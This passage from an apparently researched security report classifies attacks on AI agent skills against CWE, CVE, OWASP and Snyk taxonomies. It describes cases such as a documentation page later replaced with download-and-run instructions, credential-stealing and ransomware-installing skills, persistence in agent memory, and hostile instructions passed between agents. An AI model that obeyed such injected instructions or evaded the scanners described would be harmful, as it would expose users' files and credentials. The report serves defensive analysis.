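| Supply-chain risk: unverified downloads | CWE-494 | Downloading and running code without adequately checking its origin and integrity | Inferred | Close |
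| Supply-chain risk: outside code or content | CWE-829 | Including functionality from a source outside the product's intended control | Published | Close, but broad |
| Any category: deliberate malice | CWE-506 | Containing code that appears to be malicious | Published | Close for code, unclear for text |

**Unverified downloads** are one of the best matches. A skill that fetches a script from the web and runs it unchecked fits CWE-494 almost word for word, as does Plugin4Shell, in which agents downloaded plugins without comparing them with the pinned hash. The match is weaker for unpinned packages, because an installer can verify a download and still install a malicious new release. Verification also helps only if the expected checksum comes from a trustworthy source, since an attacker can publish a correct checksum for malware.

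**Exposed credentials** also fit well when the cause is carelessness. The Claude Code flaw that could leak API keys was labeled CWE-522, which suits a skill that passes a password in a web address equally well. CWE has more specific entries for some of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found in skills, such as CWE-532 for secrets in log files and CWE-798 for hard-coded credentials. These labels are useful because they point to a repair. CWE-201 is less informative because its wording can cover both deliberate theft and a developer's mistake of sending too much data to a legitimate service.

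**Excess privilege** (CWE-250) describes the agent's failure to confine skills, but it doesn't help find the dangerous ones. The GIF skill that installed ransomware had the same privileges as the harmless original, so CWE-250 would apply equally to both. This makes it a weaker match than it looks, although MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses in AI products gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it.

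In April 2026, that collection listed 17 weaknesses, including CWE-1427 and CWE-250 but none of the other five entries in the table. A developer who used only this list to review an extension could overlook unverified downloads and embedded malware. MITRE expects to revise the list often.

### Why prompt injection fits poorly

MITRE's *CWE-1427* lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name, but its definition is narrower and concerns how an application combines outside input with its developer's instructions. MITRE says a different entry may be needed when the prompt draws on third-party sources that the application should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. Examples of such sources are a web page fetched by a skill and a skill from an unknown author.

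Published records often combine CWE-1427 with another entry. For example, opening a hostile code repository in the programming environment Eclipse Theia could replace the AI's system instructions with an attacker's. The GCVE vulnerability database lists this flaw under both CWE-829, for bringing in outside files, and CWE-1427, for their effect on the model. This flaw is probably the closest published parallel to a malicious skill, except that a user chooses to install a skill.

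CWE-1427 is also still rare. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, linked only 32 vulnerabilities to it in early December 2026. At least one does not belong there, because it is a flaw in how the IBM i operating system calls a program library and involves no language model. Someone may have mistyped CWE-427, which covers programs that look for their components in unsafe places. With so few records, a handful of errors would distort any measure of prompt injection based on CWE-1427.

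CWE categories are the worst fit for instructions that are harmful only in context, such as the one in *Skill-Inject* to copy finished files to a server. The agent is supposed to follow the skill, so it has not confused data with instructions. The same instruction could serve a company's normal backup or a theft, so a CWE label for the instruction itself would have to apply to both.

An alternative is to look for the weakness in the agent. If the agent uploads files without checking whether the user has authorised the upload, CWE-862 (missing authorisation) seems to fit. This reading is inferred from the CWE definition. It identifies something a developer can change, but it does not help a marketplace decide whether to list the skill.

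MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. It argues that the boundary between instructions and data matters less for CWE than many AI researchers think, because CWE describes insecure behaviour whatever causes it. This approach works when the behaviour is clearly insecure, such as running a stranger's commands, but it does not settle cases where one company permits an upload and another forbids it.

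MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) later announced a major revision of the catalogue, CWE 5.0, on 28 October. It contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. For CWE-1427, the revision changed only the examples, so the advice about untrusted sources still applies.

### Flaws in agents and malice in extensions

The CVE system works much better for a flaw in an agent, such as CVE-2026-25253, than for an extension written as malware, which nobody can patch. Snyk's entry for postmark-mcp, for example, has a CWE label but no CVE number.

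Some malicious packages do have CVE numbers. GCVE's *CWE-506* includes a CVE record for coffe-script, an npm package that stole login keys. CVELogic's *CWE-506* lists CVE-2026-45758, for a malicious version of Guardrails AI that an attacker published on PyPI in May 2026. The second case suits CVE better, because Guardrails AI is a legitimate product and its users can check the record to see which version to avoid. A legitimate skill hijacked by an attacker could get a similar record if its author numbered the versions, but the skill format does not require version numbers.

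CWE has a category for embedded malicious code, CWE-506. GCVE's *Embedded Malicious Code* links 553 records to it, including GitHub advisories for malicious packages, while Radical Notion's *CWE-506* counts only 105 CVEs. The databases may differ in coverage and date, but the gap suggests that many known cases of malicious code have no CVE number.

However, CWE-506 does not distinguish a package that steals passwords from one that mines cryptocurrency. It also refers to malicious code, and it is unclear whether a sentence in SKILL.md counts as code. This uncertainty is a large problem for skills, since most of the weaknesses that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in malicious skills were in that file.

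CVE Find's *CWE-507 Detail*, which reproduces MITRE's entry for Trojan horses, suggests that ordinary weaknesses can often describe malicious code, although nobody has studied this closely. This works for the GIF skill, whose download matches CWE-494, but an honest developer's careless installer would get the same label. Recording CWE-506 for the apparent intent and a second entry for the method would preserve both. The Trojan horse entry also links to "Install Malicious Extension" in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, which describes what the attacker does without requiring a flaw in any product.

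Whether a case gets a CVE can also depend on whether the agent acts on a hostile file before or after the user approves. The Claude Code flaws, which took effect before the user had agreed to anything, received CVE numbers, but Anthropic saw no flaw in running the GIF skill after the user had approved it.

Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February 2026, but the plugin and skill advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues describe in detail concern OpenClaw's own code. A company that followed only the advisories would have known when to update OpenClaw, but not which skills to remove.

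## How the published taxonomies agree and differ

Besides the fourteen patterns, four published schemes classify the risks of agent skills or of agents in general: Li and colleagues' taxonomy, two top-ten lists from OWASP, and the categories in Snyk's scanner. They describe many of the same attacks but count different things, because they were written from different material and for different readers.

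| Scheme | How its makers derived it | What one entry describes | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen patterns | Open coding of 500 skills, within four existing categories | A suspicious feature of a skill's files | Researchers and scanner developers |
| Li and colleagues' taxonomy | Published attacks, plus analysis of the skill format | A route of attack | Specification writers, agent developers and marketplaces |
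| OWASP's list for skills | Expert judgement, illustrated with published cases | An attack, a flaw or a missing safeguard | Security teams and developers |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Expert judgement | Mostly a way in which an agent can fail or be attacked | Organisations that build or use agents |
| Snyk's categories | Manual review of hundreds of skills | A finding that a scanner can report | Marketplaces and people installing skills |

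### Li and colleagues' nineteen scenarios

Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from two lists of attacks. For the first, they searched research databases, vulnerability records, security companies' reports and marketplace notices for attacks published since October 2025. For the second, they examined each feature of the skill format's design and listed the attacks it fails to prevent, whether or not anyone had reported them. Merging the lists let them include attacks that nobody would find by reading published skills.

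The seven categories follow the stages of an attack. Two cover how a malicious skill reaches users and gains their trust, three cover what it does when it runs, and two cover effects that outlast the session or reach other agents.

| Category | Scenarios | Origin | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Imitated names, manipulated rankings, hijacked repositories, packages invented by a model, copies that survive a takedown | Distribution | Available now, except for surviving copies (open) |
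| Consent abuse | The consent gap, changes after installation, declarations that some agents ignore | Specification | Needs a new specification |
| Prompt injection | Instructions written into the skill, instructions in fetched content | Specification | Open for the skill's own text, available now for fetched content |
| Code execution | Malicious scripts, dependencies that turn malicious, code fetched from a web address | Product, distribution and specification, respectively | Available now, except for fetched code (new specification) |
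| Data exfiltration | Theft of credentials, environment variables or source code | Product | Needs a new specification |
| Persistence | Altered memory or instruction files, altered settings | Product | Available now |
| Spread between agents | Instructions passed from one agent to the next | Specification | Needs a new specification |

The origin label helps identify who has to act. "Product" means the specification leaves a choice to each agent's developers, who can make a safer one on their own. A change to the specification would have to go through the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the format. Its members build separate agents, and a new rule would work only if they adopted it.

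Only one of the seven scenarios that originate in the specification can be repaired now, compared with five of the six that originate in distribution. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the problems that are hardest to fix lie in the format itself. Exfiltration is awkward to classify because it originates in the product, but its repair, a binding declaration of what each skill may read and contact, needs a new specification.

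Some mitigation may already be possible for a problem labelled "needs a new specification". Li and colleagues apply the label to changes made after installation, but also suggest that agents could already ask for approval again when a skill's content changes. The label "available now" can describe a fix that few people use, such as a sandbox that is off by default.

The evidence label has three grades. Eight scenarios have the strongest public support, eight are supported by a single demonstration or case, and three are supported only by reasoning from the design. The theft of secrets from environment variables is one of those three, but it deserves a higher grade because Liu, Chen and colleagues had already found 58 malicious skills that both collected such secrets and sent data to an outside address.

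The evidence for persistence is weaker than its label suggests. Li and colleagues list only one incident under it, the pair of Claude Code flaws, in which the hostile settings came from a code repository and no skill was involved. Their criteria exclude defects in an agent's code and require each incident to involve skills specifically, so they should have excluded the pair.

### OWASP's two lists

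The June edition of OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is version 0.5, although OWASP (2026) had labelled the list version 1.0 on the project's page in March. A project lead and six co-leaders wrote it with help from volunteers, and anyone can propose an entry through a web form. OWASP cites published cases for each risk but does not explain how it chose or ranked the ten.

The severity ratings largely match the kind of entry. The two Critical entries, Malicious Skills and Supply Chain Compromise, describe attacks. The four High entries, Over-Privileged Skills, Insecure Metadata, Weak Isolation and Unsafe Deserialization, describe technical flaws. In unsafe deserialization, an agent runs hidden code while loading a skill's settings. The four Medium entries, Update Drift, Poor Scanning, No Governance and Cross-Platform Reuse, describe bad practice. A company can use this mixture as a checklist,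 but it would be a poor basis for counting incidents because one malicious skill could fall under half the entries.

Update Drift covers both failing to install a security fix and automatically installing a malicious update. Someone who learns only that a skill has "update drift" therefore does not know whether to update it.

OWASP also misreports some of its evidence. It states that all the malicious skills Snyk confirmed combined malicious code with hostile instructions, but Snyk's figure was 91%. It says simple pattern matching missed 13.4% of critically flawed skills, but 13.4% is the share of all skills in which Snyk found a critical problem. It also presents 26.1% as a result from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, when NVIDIA was quoting Liu and colleagues' survey, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for independent confirmation of that survey.

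In its entry on Cross-Platform Reuse, OWASP argues that skills lose their security settings when people move them between products with different file formats. The entry wrongly lists skill.json as Claude Code's format. Claude Code uses SKILL.md, as do many other agents. The risk is still real, because products treat the allowed-tools field differently.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 and shaped by hundreds of experts (OWASP, 2025), covers agents as a whole, including those with no extensions. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) explains that the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers who redirect an agent through untrusted content such as documents, emails or messages from other agents. Other entries cover poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another.

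Li and colleagues confuse the two lists when they attribute "Identity and Privilege Abuse" to the skills list. That entry belongs to the list for agentic applications, and the nearest entry in the skills list is "Over-Privileged Skills."

### Snyk's scanner categories

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues derived Snyk's categories by reading hundreds of skills, much as Liu and colleagues had done, but gave each category its own scanner. They refer to eight categories and list nine:

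- **Critical:** prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads.
- **High:** careless handling of credentials, and secrets written into the skill.
- **Medium:** exposure to third-party content, unverifiable dependencies, direct access to money, and changes to system services.

Only the Critical categories are meant to indicate an active attack, while the others identify exposure. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction by basing severity on both how dangerous a pattern is and how likely it is to be malicious.

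The categories differ in how well they separate malicious skills from the rest. Snyk's scanners found direct access to money in 8.7% of ClawHub skills and 10% of confirmed malicious ones, so it is almost useless as a sign of malice, although it does identify skills where a mistake could be expensive. Changes to system services were a much better sign, appearing in 7.6% of ClawHub skills and 39.5% of confirmed malicious ones.

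The scanners for malicious code and suspicious downloads flagged all the confirmed malicious skills. But the team reviewed only skills that its scanners had flagged, so this result does not show whether the scanners missed any malicious skills.

### Classifying the skill with the changed page

The skill that AIR tested in June 2026 is hard to classify under every scheme. It sent agents to a documentation page that AIR controlled, and AIR later replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. Li and colleagues classify the case themselves. The table's other placements are inferred from each scheme's definitions.

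| Scheme | Nearest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen patterns | External script fetching (SC2) | Covers fetched code, but the skill fetched instructions |
| Li and colleagues | Indirect injection and changes after installation | Covers the source and the delay, but the skill's own files never changed |
| OWASP, skills | Update Drift | Covers changes after approval, but mainly to the skill itself |
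| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent Goal Hijack | Covers the hostile page, but not the delay |
| Snyk | Unverifiable dependencies | Explicitly includes instructions loaded from elsewhere |

SC2 describes what eventually happened on users' machines, where the agent downloaded and ran a script. But at the time of review, neither the skill nor the page contained an instruction to do so. The four prompt injection patterns do not fit, because they concern text in the skill. The survey would therefore have counted the skill as clean unless it had some other weakness. MalSkillBench's dimensions of vector, behaviour and placement would not record the delay either.

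Li and colleagues come closest to describing the whole attack because they label both how and when the hostile text arrived. The two labels lead to different fixes. For indirect injection, an agent can treat the page as untrusted, which is already possible today. For changes after installation, it can tie the user's approval to a hash of the skill, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this would not have worked here, so a defender should follow the first label.

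The "heartbeat" skill for the website Moltbook runs unsupervised every few hours and tells the agent to check for a new version and download fresh instructions from the site. The site's operator could therefore change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill without another review. Snyk's "unverifiable dependencies" is the single category that fits this skill most precisely, probably because Snyk's researchers had seen a similar one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found unverifiable dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of confirmed malicious ones.

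A precise category does not guarantee a warning. AIR reports that its skill passed multiple scanners, including Snyk's. Either Snyk's scanner missed the link, or a Medium finding was not enough to fail the skill.

### Codes that change meaning

The meaning of a short code such as E4 depends on the paper. Liu and colleagues' January 2026 survey and Liu, Chen and colleagues' February study assign several codes differently, even though they share four authors, including the first. The counts below are matches in the survey's sample of 1,218 skills and cases in the February study's 157 malicious skills.

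| Code | January survey | Matches | February study | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | Context leakage | 28 | Network reconnaissance | 0 |
| SC1 | Unpinned dependencies | 156 | Command injection | 5 |
| P3 | Instructions to send material out | 18 | Leakage of context or other data | 35 |

The February list has no code for unpinned dependencies, and context leakage has moved to P3. Comparing the codes alone therefore can't show that malicious skills rarely leave dependencies unpinned or never leak the user's conversation. The severity of SC1 also rises from Low to High, which makes sense only if the code's meaning has changed.

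The new list suits the February study, which sorts patterns by the stage of an attack and so has to include network scanning and command injection. Giving those patterns new codes would have avoided the confusion. SkillSpector keeps the January meanings, so an E4 alarm from that scanner still concerns the user's conversation.

SkillSpector's codes AST1 to AST8 create a different clash, because OWASP numbers its skill risks AST01 to AST10. In SkillSpector, AST stands for "abstract syntax tree", a structured representation of program code. Its AST4 is a script that starts another program, while OWASP's AST04 is Insecure Metadata.

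OWASP's codes for its language-model list are also unstable. The skills list refers to excessive agency, which means giving an agent more freedom to act than it should have, as LLM08 in one entry and LLM09 in two others. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems...* that OWASP moved this risk from sixth to third in the 2026 edition. If the codes still follow the ranking, neither LLM08 nor LLM09 is correct in either edition, and LLM03, which the skills list uses for supply-chain risk, would now mean excessive agency. A code is therefore reliable only if the writer also gives the risk's name and the edition.

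### Shared causes and different repairs

Three features recur in the cases these schemes try to classify. Extensions act with authority inherited from the user or the agent, ordinary text can work as a command, and trust granted at installation continues after something changes. The table compares six cases on only the last two features because all six involve inherited authority.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Text worked as a command | Trust outlasted a change | Intent | Who could repair it |
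|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Server code | No | Yes | Theft | npm, and users who had installed it |
| GIF skill with ransomware | Script | No | Yes, approval covered a later download | Demonstration | Agent developers |
| Claude Code flaws | The agent | No | No, the harm came before approval | Accidental flaw | Anthropic |
| Fake Paperclip skills | Setup guide | Yes | Yes | Theft | Marketplaces, and users with copies |
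| Skill with the changed page | Outside page | Yes | Yes | Demonstration | Agent developers and marketplaces |
| Skills that print passwords | Script | No | No | Accident | Skill authors |

Limiting what an extension can reach is the most general defence, but it would have done little against postmark-mcp, which needed access to outgoing mail to work.

Only two of the six cases depended on text working as a command, which is a reason not to attribute every agent incident to prompt injection. The six cases are a selection, so they do not show how common each cause is.

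The differences in the last two columns matter most after an incident, because they determine whether a bug report, a patch or a takedown can help. No scheme records both properties. The origin label used by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it does not distinguish an honest author from a malicious one.

### What the four categories leave out

Liu and colleagues examined one copy of each skill, so their four categories could not cover listings that rise in the rankings through fake downloads, skills that change after installation, or copies that survive a takedown. Observing these requires marketplace records or repeated visits.

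A language model that helps write a skill may refer to a software package that does not exist. An attacker who notices can publish malware under that name, and the skill will install it the next time it runs. This can happen without a malicious author, a hijacked account or any change to the skill's files. Li and colleagues cite a report by the company Aikido Security of attackers registering package names that skills had already mentioned. A marketplace could check that every package exists when an author submits a skill, but it would also need to confirm that each package is the right one.

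Persistence is the most serious omission, because deleting the skill does not undo the changes it made. Snyk found changes to system services in about 30 of its 76 malicious skills (39.5%), so they are not rare among known attacks. The evidence that skills alter agent memory is weaker. OWASP says on its project page that ClawHavoc skills wrote instructions into OpenClaw's memory and identity files, but it cites no source, and Li and colleagues do not list persistence among the campaign's techniques. SkillSpector has since added patterns for both kinds of persistence.

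The four categories also do not cover attacks that spread between agents. A malicious skill could make one agent include hostile instructions in its messages to other agents, which trust the messages and pass the instructions on. A single installation could then affect an agent with much greater access, such as one that manages a company's live systems, even though nobody installed the skill on that agent.

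Li and colleagues base this scenario on earlier research into agents infecting one another and found no documented case involving skills, so the omission has probably not distorted the survey's counts. The omission matters more to companies that link several agents, because inspecting each agent's own skills would not reveal the infection. Li and colleagues recommend that agents give messages from other agents no more authority than a user's request. That would limit the damage, but developers of different agents would have to agree on the rule, and they have no common standard for such trust yet.
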